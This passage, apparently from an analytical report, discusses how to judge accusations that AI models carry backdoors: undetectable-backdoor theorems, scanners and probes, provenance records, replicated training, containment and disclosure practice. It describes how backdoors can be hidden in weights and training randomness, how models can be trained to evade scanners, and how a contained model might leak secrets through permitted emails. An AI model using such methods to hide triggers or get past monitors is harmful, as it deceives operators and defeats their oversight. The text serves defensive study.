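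The accused developer can train its model to be harder to fool. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to resist doctored pictures, its score on a false claim fell from 94.3% to 32.5%. That is below most of their intermediate thresholds but still above the lowest ones. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell, from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times longer. An innocent developer would have to accept these drawbacks to pass a test that someone else designed.

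The most useful defence of a genuine photograph is often an earlier copy. If a detector finds an AI watermark in a version circulating online, the photographer can produce the original file without the watermark, ideally with a trusted timestamp from before the accusation. The timestamp matters because a liar could generate a picture, remove its watermark and present the cleaned file as the original. But a timestamp proves only that the file existed by that date, since anyone can timestamp a fake. Other people's photographs of the same event would be better evidence, but a lone witness with a phone may have neither those nor a timestamp.

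## What inspecting a model can and cannot rule out

When someone claims that a model contains a backdoor, its operator rarely has separate evidence that could refute the claim, so the obvious response is to inspect the model. Inspection finds many of the backdoors that researchers have planted. But there is a proof that some backdoors would escape any practical inspection, and an accuser can cite it against any model that passes.

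### A signature check inside the model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out how to change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. It can then sell this service to applicants.

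The researchers define two levels of secrecy. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if people who can only submit inputs and read the outputs cannot tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if people cannot tell the two apart even with access to the complete model, including every weight. Both definitions cover only tests that run in a practical amount of computing time.

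The first construction works on any classifier and achieves black-box secrecy. It uses digital signatures like those on camera files, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check alongside the original model. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check replaces the original model's answer with whatever the trainer wants. Practically no ordinary input contains a valid signature, so ordinary inputs still get the original model's answer.

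If the signature is 256 bits long and each message has one valid signature, a random guess succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ tries. No feasible number of random trials would therefore be enough to find an input that activates the backdoor, whereas 300,000 fresh trials would probably have been enough for the Qwen upload. Studying the weights does not help a tester find such an input either, though she might notice the signature check, which the researchers made no effort to hide. Catching one applicant with a doctored form also does not help her make another such form.

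The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Nobody has proved that these one-way functions exist, but if they don't, much of the cryptography that protects the bank's other systems is breakable too.

### Hiding the backdoor from someone who has the weights

The second construction achieves white-box secrecy, but for a much narrower class of models, namely networks with one hidden layer. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the final layer.

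In one version, known as random Fourier features, the hidden layer computes cosines. The dishonest trainer draws that layer's weights from a rigged source, so they look like ordinary random numbers but follow a repeating pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's decision. To distinguish the rigged numbers from ordinary ones, an inspector would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers consider these problems hard enough to base quantum-resistant encryption on them. Another version, for networks that use ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero), relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data, a problem called sparse PCA.

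In both versions the trainer tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could dictate the training data and the program, verify that the company had used both, and still receive a backdoored model.

One weakness of the construction is that anyone who sees an application before and after the company has doctored it can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can efficiently find manipulations of the cosine version at least as effective as the trainer's. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their hidden backdoor could survive the training of most modern networks, which also start from random weights but then adjust all of them. They show that any network can be rewritten so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged, so the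 signature backdoor can survive further training.

### What the July 2026 paper adds

The 2022 backdoors would no longer be hidden from white-box inspection if someone found a fast way to solve the underlying problems. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues described a backdoor that stays hidden even from an inspector with unlimited computing power. It is built into deep networks rather than networks with a single hidden layer.

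The first layer of these networks compresses n input values into m values, where m is smaller than n, using random weights that training never changes. Training can adjust the later layers, as long as they do not stretch or shrink differences too much. The secret key is a pattern of n values, each +1 or −1, that the first layer maps to nearly zero. Adding this pattern to an input therefore barely changes the output, even if the input looks very different. A system that compares pictures might treat two visibly different pictures as the same. In the 2022 backdoors, by contrast, a small change to the input reverses the answer.

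An honestly drawn first layer also has such patterns by chance, but finding one would take an impractical amount of computing. The dishonest trainer chooses the pattern first and then draws weights to fit it. A backdoored network therefore differs from an honest one mainly in what its trainer knows, which an inspector cannot learn from the weights. The proof still relies on cryptographic assumptions to show that nobody else can find an equally good pattern.

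The weights of backdoored and honest networks differ very slightly in their statistics. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, for any test, the share of backdoored networks flagged exceeds the share of honest ones flagged by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of inputs and m is the number of values they are compressed to. With a million inputs compressed to 100 values, the limit is about one percentage point, so a test that flagged 5% of honest networks would flag at most about 6% of backdoored ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

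They also built a small example that compares pictures of clothing and compresses each picture from 784 pixels to 256 values. For this example, the formula gives a gap of about 0.57, which would allow quite a good test for the backdoor. The example shows that the backdoor works, but the theorem gives little assurance that it is hidden in a network of this shape.

### How an accuser can use the theorems

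These theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that any deployed model has one. The white-box results cover networks very different from commercial language models. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 extension to language models, but it is far from practical, and even models without a backdoor would have to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

The constructions also need a dishonest trainer. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who can only slip documents into the training data has much less power. A model trained on poisoned examples has to learn from them which inputs are triggers, so it won't pick up a rule that is too hard to learn, such as a signature check. Any rule it can learn can also be learned by a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In experiments on four language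 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a defender who has only heard a rumour has no examples of the trigger. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. But it does mean the theorems support suspicion of a supplier, such as Alibaba or Anthropic, much better than suspicion of an outsider like the Pravda network.

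Even against a supplier, the theorems are not evidence of guilt, because they are true whether or not its model is backdoored. But they help an accuser by weakening the supplier's defence. When the supplier publishes a clean scan, the accuser can reply that a competent spy would have used a backdoor that no scan can find, and a second scan would not answer this.

### Scanners for open-weight models

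Scanners do quite well against the backdoors researchers usually plant. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three regularities. First, backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so prompting them with the formatting marks of a conversation can make them repeat fragments of them, sometimes including the trigger. Second, a trigger dominates the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which parts of a prompt affect the next word) and makes the output much less random. Third, an incomplete or garbled trigger often works, so the scanner does not need to find the exact phrase.

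The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The backdoors in these poisoned models all produced a fixed response. For backdoors that made a model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

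Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would be only about four times as likely to flag a compromised model as a clean one.

The method also depends on the model memorising its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this premise in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* on a model with a less literal trigger, an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and found only weak signs of memorisation.

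Other scanners compare a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, planted a backdoor that makes a model write code that sends web requests to the wrong host, which is close to what people feared from Qwen. A script lists the words that fine-tuning affected most, and a language model reads this list along with a description of the fine-tuning's purpose. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%).

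That is an unusually large clean sample, but the reviewer succeeded only under narrow conditions. When Bulut planted the same backdoor with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, the reviewer found none of the 48 backdoored models. It also missed all 12 models that changed a single character of the host name. A comparison of how the two models responded to six example tasks took little compute and did better, finding 46 of the original 47 models and 41 of the 48 LoRA models. All of these models had 270 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

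An attacker who knows how the scanner works can also train a model to evade it. Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that identified part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. But the method failed on every model that Khilar trained to evade it, and the backdoors in those models still worked perfectly. An early version also wrongly flagged two of six clean models that differed only in their training settings, though a correction removed both errors.

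Results for one kind of backdoor are weak evidence about another. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports about 96% accuracy for a new scanner that looks for backdoors in models that locate objects in pictures. An earlier scanner scored 50% on the same backdoors, no better than chance.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, reached a similar conclusion after a multi-year programme on hidden backdoors. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that methods for one type of AI often failed on another. Analysing weights worked best on small models. Searching for an input that sets off the backdoor worked better on larger ones but needed far more computing, and they consider the traditional methods infeasible for today's largest language models.

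They also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker could exploit that. A scanner that finds such a weakness has found a real fault, but an accuser could easily present the fault as sabotage.

### Auditors who know there is something to find

In the Trojan Detection Challenge, teams tried to recover the triggers for behaviours planted in language models. Khilar reports that the main family of methods reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean finding every trigger. The organisers considered this comparable to picking sentences at random.

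Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had better results in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams discovered the objective. Those three could query the model and also had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it. The teams could observe the objective's effects in ordinary conversations because it was not a triggered backdoor. The exercise could not show how often the same auditors would accuse a clean model of having a hidden objective, because the only model they examined did have one.

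Bulut describes a study in which a language model examined pairs of fine-tuned models, one backdoored and one clean, and picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged models individually, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. An operator with a suspect model usually has to judge it individually, without a clean version for comparison. In another study Bulut describes, two language models audited 103 public models that the researchers had not altered. One auditor flagged two models. The other flagged one and gave no verdict on the remaining 102, so despite its low false-positive rate, it did not clear any models.

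### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Given one triggered and one ordinary input, such a probe would give the triggered one the higher score more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though their designers had trained them without the trigger.

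Recognising a trigger is easier than disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, yet switching off many of these features rarely stopped the models from changing language.

A probe of this kind reacts only when a trigger appears, so it can't rule out a hidden trigger before the model is used. During use, it could block a harmful output, which would lower the possible loss L in the operator's calculation.

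To look for traces of a trigger in advance, Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then search a large set of other prompts for places where the two models differ. The clean model was not trained on the trigger, so it does not reproduce the trigger's effect. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the difference between the models was about 200 standard deviations from its ordinary level on trigger prompts, and about 4 on related prompts. An inspector who does not know the trigger may have only the weaker signal. The method also found traces of censorship and of models that deliberately underperform. But it produces a ranked list of prompts even when the suspect model is clean, so someone still has to judge whether the top prompts indicate hidden behavior.

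### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose an operator gives a 1% probability to a backdoor, and its threshold for withdrawing the model is 0.4%, as in the example at the start. It buys a scan that detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If the scan is clean, the probability falls to

(0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.1%,

and the operator can keep the model. If the scan flags the model, the probability rises to about 15%. The model is still probably clean, but the operator should withdraw it or investigate further.

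Now suppose that half of the backdoors the operator fears are undetectable. The scanner flags models with those backdoors only as often as clean ones, 5% of the time. A backdoored model then passes with probability 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 52.5%, and a clean scan leaves

(0.01 × 0.525) / (0.01 × 0.525 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.55%.

This is still above the threshold, so the clean result is not enough. A better scanner would not help much, since even one that caught every detectable backdoor and never flagged a clean model would leave 0.5%. With the original scanner, a clean result is enough only if less than about a third of the feared backdoors are undetectable.

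The dispute therefore depends on that share, which nobody can measure. The theorems alone are a poor reason to set it at half for a language model. But a backdoor can escape a particular scanner without any cryptography, as the LoRA models escaped Bulut's reviewer. An operator should include in that share every kind of backdoor that the scanner's designers have not tested it against, which could easily bring the share above a third.

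The wording of a verdict can also mislead. Tanveer's scanner, described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and labelled the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, "suspicious". On these figures, a clean model is five times as likely as a backdoored one to be labelled "suspicious", so the label should lower a 1% estimate that a model is backdoored to about 0.2%. Tanveer developed the scanner on these same few models, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, a headline saying that a scan had found a model suspicious would frighten customers even though the result was mildly reassuring.

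Mass scanning would produce many such headlines. Among 10,000 clean models on a public site, the scanner with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 500, and a competitor could truthfully announce that any one of them had failed a security scan.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator might be able to make a backdoor useless without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen.

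Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n, as on a clock with n hours, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels out. Even if an attacker knows that the program fails on x and y, this no longer matters, because the program is unlikely to receive that pair. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the process 101 times with different values of u and takes the most common result, that result will be right about 99% of the time.

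The same idea works for a model when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical form. If they depend almost linearly on the inputs, the method estimates the answer for an input by querying the model at random points on a line through that input and extrapolating from the results. A backdoor that affects only that input, or inputs close to it, then has almost no influence on the estimate.

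The guarantee holds for every input, including one the attacker has chosen. With a probability extremely close to one, the answer is within a stated margin of what a clean reference model, which the supplier does not control, would give. The supplied model must be accurate on most inputs, which the operator can test with a sample. The operator also has to know that the task has the right form, but does not have to trust the supplier.

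This method reduces accuracy because extending the line magnifies small errors. For a linear task with n inputs, the basic version magnifies them by a factor of 20n. Suppose a model values houses from 100 measurements and is within $1 of the correct linear formula for nearly all of them. The method guarantees the cleaned valuations only to within $2,000. If the errors in the correct answers are harmless random noise, an improved version reduces the growth to roughly n^0.9. For polynomials of degree d, which allow squares and products of the inputs, the factor is on the order of (nd²)^d, or about 160,000 with 100 inputs and degree 2.

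Accuracy suffers much less for "Fourier-heavy" functions, such as shallow decision trees, which combine a limited number of simple patterns in yes-or-no inputs. The method produces a complete clean model of these functions with an error of the same order as the original's, but the original must already be extremely accurate. For trees with n inputs and a depth of at most the base-2 logarithm of n, the original's error rate must be on the order of 1/n², or about one in a million for 1,000 inputs.

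The proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range, but data about real houses and loan applications is not. Nobody has shown that the right answers to questions people ask a chatbot have any of these simple forms. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day protect real models.

The methods available for language models offer no such guarantee. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, a specialised form of retraining, improved backdoor removal in the tested models when the trigger was unknown. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because part of the backdoor may remain after treatment and the operator cannot be certain that the model is clean.

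## Provenance, repeated training and containment

In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign messages and agree on secret keys. The curves came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes as well as designing them, and which did not explain how it had chosen the numbers behind them. Some people suspected a backdoor for the next 26 years. Nobody found one, but failing to find a backdoor does not prove there is none, and the same is true of AI models. Anthropic's model Claude largely settled the question in October 2026 by working out how the NSA had made the curves.

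### The missing record

Each curve consists of the solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a large prime. Its security depends on an operation that is easy to do but impractical to undo, except on a few rare curves where undoing it is also easy. A new class of these weak curves became public in 1997, so a standards committee decided to include randomly generated curves, which were unlikely to belong to any rare class, even an undiscovered one. Checking a random curve was still difficult then, and an NSA representative offered to provide suitable ones, as Koblitz and Menezes (2015) recount in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*.

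The NSA also published a seed for each curve, a 160-bit number that anyone can put through a standard hash function to confirm that it produces the curve. Hashes are impractical to reverse, so the NSA could not have started with a weak curve and worked back to a seed. But it could have tried one seed after another until it got a weak curve. The standards called such curves "verifiably random". The BADA55 Research Team, a group of cryptographers, considers this term deceptive because users can verify the hash but not whether the seed was chosen at random.

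Koblitz and Menezes thought a search of this kind very unlikely. If the NSA had secretly known how to break one in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) of the curves that everyone else considered safe, it could have found one by trying about 2⁴⁸ seeds. But about 2²⁰⁹ curves would have shared the weakness, and outside researchers would have had to overlook a family that large for decades. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a cleverer search that needed a family of only 2⁶¹ weak curves. Koblitz and Menezes replied that the NSA almost certainly lacked the capacity for that computation in 1997.

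These arguments convinced most specialists, but they relied on guesses about what the NSA had known. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician said to have generated the seeds, remembered hashing a joke sentence, possibly one asking for a pay rise, but could not recall its exact words. In 2019 NIST said it had no relevant documents, in response to a freedom-of-information request reproduced in Weis's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*.

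A real backdoor in another standard, Dual_EC, made the silence look worse. Dual_EC generated random numbers using two points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. Anyone who knew a number k for which Q = kP could predict its output and work out other people's keys. The NSA had supplied P and Q without explanation, and a product had to use those points to get government certification. In 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had planted a backdoor in Dual_EC. Reuters then reported that the agency had secretly paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products.

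The trick does not work on the NIST curves, but Koblitz and Menezes write that public perception of all elliptic-curve cryptography "took a big hit". Its use did not noticeably fall. They saw no plausible reason to distrust the NIST curves but recommended other curves, partly for speed and partly to "keep everybody happy".

Designers of newer curves tried to leave themselves little choice over the parameters. SafeCurves' *Rigidity*, a page on Bernstein and Lange's website, treats this as a requirement for trust. For Curve25519, Bernstein published his requirements and took the smallest coefficient that met them. A sceptic can still ask who chose the requirements, but can repeat every later step. As recently as March 2026, the blockchain company Chia was still pointing readers of its *trusting the curve* (2026) to the case against the NIST curves.

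### A generator started from the clock

*Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the puzzle to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke sentence. In under half an hour, Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock.

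Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) shows that the seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd that the generator produced after starting at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

This leaves very little room for a deliberate choice. The NSA made the curves over two years, or about 63 million seconds. Valsorda generously assumes that the agency could have picked any of those seconds, and then any of the first 16 acceptable curves. That gives about a billion candidates, or 2³⁰, whereas Bernstein and Lange's search required about 2⁷⁰. If one curve in 2⁴⁰ had been secretly weak, the chance of finding even one among a billion would have been about one in a thousand.

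The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published. Nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others, though Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves covers them. The result can't rule out a weakness that nobody planted, such as a flaw in the mathematics of all elliptic curves.

Valsorda says practitioners had no serious concerns even before the discovery, but years of speculation had damaged confidence in sound cryptography. A one-line note in 1997 would have prevented most of this. Investigators searched for a sentence that had never existed, and Valsorda and other contributors put up $12,288. The answer came just as the industry was preparing to replace the curves.

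A provenance record also has to be checked. The Brainpool standard of 2005 published a procedure so that anyone could confirm how its curves had been generated. Apparently nobody tried it until the BADA55 Research Team did and found that none of the curves below 512 bits had come from that procedure.

### Signatures and lists of ingredients

A developer can keep similar records for an AI model. The easiest to produce is a digital signature on the model's files, which works like a camera's signature on a photograph. If the model's signature is valid, nobody has changed the weights since the developer signed them.

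A signature also protects the developer from one kind of false accusation. If someone plants a backdoor in a copy of Qwen and then claims to have discovered it, they can't show Alibaba's signature on the altered file. But a valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor planted by the developer itself. The protection also depends on the signing key, and a developer that has to revoke a key may cast doubt on genuine files, as Nikon did with its cameras.

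The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a common tool for signing models in April 2025. Nvidia says it has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025. Signing costs almost nothing, so a large developer has little excuse for not signing its models.

A bill of materials lists a product's components, which for a model include its base model, datasets and software. With an accurate list, the hospital described earlier could find a renamed descendant of Qwen in minutes, but it still would not know whether that model behaves like Qwen.

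These lists mostly rely on what developers choose to declare. The count of more than 113,000 Qwen-derived models that Hugging Face published in 2026 probably leaves out many whose makers did not name their base model. In 2025 Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg analysed 1.86 million models on the site and found that descriptions of adapted models tended to be shorter and more formulaic than those of the models they came from. Documentation therefore tends to shrink as the number of possible sources of trouble grows. A buyer can check some declarations by comparing weights, because a lightly fine-tuned model stays close to its base, but heavy retraining can hide the relationship.

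### Open training data

A few developers publish their training data as well as their models. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle releases the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, and Swiss universities did much the same for their model Apertus in September 2025. If someone claims that Pravda articles have poisoned one of these models, anybody can search its training data for them. With most open-weight models, outsiders can only question the finished model and guess whether it was poisoned.

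Some doubts remain even when a developer publishes its training data. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the experiment described earlier would be hard to spot among hundreds of millions, especially for a reader who did not know the trigger. Publication also doesn't prove that the developer trained the model only on the published data. And as with the Brainpool curves, people may assume that someone else has already checked the data.

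Developers have become less open overall. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, large developers averaged 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Some of the fall reflects new questions and newly added companies. In 2025, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 while IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do.

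### Attestation by the hardware

A customer who uses a model on someone else's servers has no model file to check. The provider might advertise one model and run another, or change the model without notice. With hardware attestation, a chip computes a hash of the software and model it has loaded and signs the hash with a key from the chip's manufacturer. The customer compares the hash with that of the approved version before sending any data. This shows that the server is running the approved model unaltered, but not that the approved model was safe.

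The customer must also trust the manufacturer. A signature from an Nvidia chip would do little to reassure a Chinese ministry that suspects Nvidia. Someone with physical access to the server can break the protection too. In October 2025, academic researchers in the United States described TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to read signing keys from servers with Intel and AMD processors. With those keys they could forge attestations, including ones for Nvidia's AI chips. Attestation therefore protects better against a remote hacker than against a dishonest data centre operator.

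In a 2025 survey by the research firm IDC, 18% of organisations said they were using this kind of protected computing in production, and 57% said they were testing it. IDC conducted the survey for an industry group that promotes the technology, and the figures cover all uses, not just AI.

### Proving what a model was trained on

None of these records connects the published data to the finished weights. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to do this, called proof of training data. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, called checkpoints, and gives them to a verifier with the training program and the data in the order it was used. The verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and checks whether the result is close to what the developer reported. Another test needs less computation. A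 model usually predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has not seen, so the verifier can check whether each checkpoint shows this advantage on the data that the developer says came just before it.

The developer should hash and timestamp the checkpoints during training. Otherwise, it could train a backdoored model and then fabricate a training history that hides the backdoor.

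Such a proof would rebut the accusation that a supplier secretly added something during training. It would not show that the declared data is safe, since a developer that openly lists 250 poisoned pages among its sources could still produce the proof. The proof also has to cover the random numbers from which training starts, because a trainer can hide a backdoor in them, as the undetectability theorems show. As with the NSA's seeds, the solution is to prevent the developer from choosing these numbers. It could commit to its data and program first, then generate all its random numbers from the result of a later public lottery.

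### Repeating the work on other companies' computers

A developer may itself suspect a backdoor in its model, since many developers rent computers from cloud providers and a dishonest provider could add one while running the training. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, tested a defence for a customer that has the data and the program but few computers of its own.

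The customer divides the training into short stretches. One provider carries out all of them, and for some stretches the customer secretly gives the same starting weights and instructions to several other providers. The customer then compares how the returned models behave. Honest providers should return models that behave almost alike, so if a provider has also taught its model to respond to a trigger, that model should stand out.

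In the main experiment, eight simulated providers were honest and eight each planted a different backdoor. The sixteen models form 120 pairs, 28 of which contain only honest models. The customer doesn't know which pairs these are, so the program looks for the 28 distances that vary least and assumes they belong to the honest pairs. It then tests whether each provider's distances fit that group.

Jia and colleagues ran this 15 times with different settings, classified 239 of 240 providers correctly, and reported an accuracy of 99.6%. In their abstract, they describe this figure as the share of malicious providers identified, but the method caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones. That false positive rate is low, but the test used the same eight attacks throughout, so the results are weaker evidence about how the method would handle an attack that nobody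 has tried.

The method assumes that dishonest providers do not cooperate. If eight of them planted the same backdoor in the same way, their models might form the tightest group, and the customer could blame the honest providers. The statistical test also needs about six honest providers to work well. With fewer, the researchers had to use a more arbitrary rule, though it classified five providers correctly in a small test on a language model that sorts news articles. The measure they used to compare models works only for classifiers, and they know of no suitable equivalent for models that generate text or images.

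The cost depends on how much of the training the customer repeats. Suppose it uses eight providers and repeats a tenth of the training on the other seven, which adds 70% to the bill. The customer then has a 10% chance of catching a dishonest provider that tampers with one stretch of training, and about a 65% chance if the provider tampers with ten. Jia and colleagues think attackers would usually need to repeat the tampering, because models tend to forget a backdoor during later training. If somebody adapted the method to text, the repetition would cost $2.1 million for a model like Tilde's, assuming the original computing cost $3 million.

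Repeating the training cannot clear a developer of writing dishonest instructions, because every honest provider would follow those same instructions. To repeat Alibaba's training, an outside examiner would need the data and program, which the company has not released.

### Why honest copies differ

Comparing hashes of the finished weights would be much simpler, but two untampered runs rarely produce identical weights. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Starting from 100 and adding 0.4 twice gives 100, because each addition rounds back down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

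A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of small units and may combine their results in a different order on another chip, or in a later run on the same chip. Because of rounding, a different order can slightly change the total. Each training step builds on the last, so these tiny differences can grow until two models trained the same way have visibly different weights. This would look like tampering to anyone who expected the models' hashes to match.

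A verifier therefore has to allow some difference, but allowing too much can let an attacker go undetected. Jia and colleagues keep the stretches of training short, so that little difference accumulates, and compare the models' behaviour rather than their weights. When they compared weights, an attacker could escape detection by making very small changes. Comparing behaviour also became unreliable when they made the training steps ten times larger, because honestly trained models then diverged too.

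In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh tried a different approach, in which the trainer calculates with extra precision and records which way it rounded whenever a result was close to the threshold between rounding up and down. The verifier copies those decisions when it repeats the training. This produced exact matches between different types of Nvidia processor, but only for fairly small models, and the records take up a lot of storage. Exact matching across the thousands of chips that train a large model would take considerable engineering work.

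### Limiting the damage instead

An operator that cannot tell whether its model has a backdoor can still reduce the harm a backdoor could do. In the calculation at the start, a 1% chance of losing $500 million justified withdrawing a model whose advantage was worth $2 million.

Now suppose the operator spends $300,000 on restrictions that cut the possible loss to $100 million. The expected loss falls to $1 million, less than the model's remaining value of $1.7 million, so the operator can keep using it until the probability reaches 1.7%. The restrictions also make the next rumour less powerful, and they protect against accidents and ordinary hackers as well as backdoors. But if they cut the possible loss only to $200 million, the expected loss would be $2 million and the operator should still withdraw the model.

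Blocking network access is the simplest restriction, and it stopped the upload in Cohere's test. An agent that needs the internet can be limited to a short list of approved addresses. Narrow permissions limit what it can do inside the organisation. For example, a coding agent can work on a copy of one project, with no access to customer records and with passwords that expire within the hour. A person or a separate program can check requests for hard-to-reverse actions, such as large payments, before they go through.

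A second model can do some of this checking cheaply. If it catches 90% of harmful requests, it cuts the loss from them by about 90%. That estimate fails if both models were built from the same poisoned base model, because they may then miss the same requests. A bill of materials can show whether two products with different names share an ancestor.

These restrictions have drawbacks. An agent without internet access can't look up current information, and staff who have to approve hundreds of harmless requests a day soon stop reading them. Information can also escape through a permitted channel. For example, a model allowed to send emails to customers could hide a password in one of them.

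Containment works least well when the danger is the model's advice. Suppose a model that reviews loan applications normally gets 3% of them wrong, and a backdoor raises this to 4% by favouring certain applicants. A reviewer who rechecks 200 decisions should expect six mistakes from a sound model and eight from the corrupted one, a difference too small to notice. She would have to recheck nearly 3,000 to have a good chance of detecting it. A military analyst whose model slightly understates one country's strength has a harder problem, because it may be years before anyone knows the right answer. The operator can compare the advice with that of an unrelated model or have a person make the same judgement separately, but both reduce the savings that made the model attractive.

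### How to publish a suspicion

True warnings can cause unnecessary alarm when they are badly reported. On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that American AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies said in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a notice the same day. Neither document named an algorithm.

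People online filled the gap with guesses, including that banks and large parts of the internet might be vulnerable within days (Johnson, 2026). Three days after the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They explained that NIST's new post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses.

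Keeping the method secret was reasonable, because criminals could have used it. Even a full list of unaffected systems might have helped them by elimination. But the government was already urging everyone to move to the new standards, so saying on the first day that the discoveries did not affect those standards would have revealed little. Anyone who has to withhold the evidence for a warning should at least state how urgent the problem is, what is known to be safe and what users should do.

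When the evidence can be public, researchers who warn about a model should identify the exact version with a hash and report how many fresh trials they ran and how often the behaviour appeared. They should give the same figures for comparable models that nobody suspects. Without this base rate, which Cohere's report on Qwen lacked, readers can't calculate a likelihood ratio. Researchers should also set out the innocent explanations, state what result would favour each, and include a test that others can run. They should disclose any commercial interest beside the finding.

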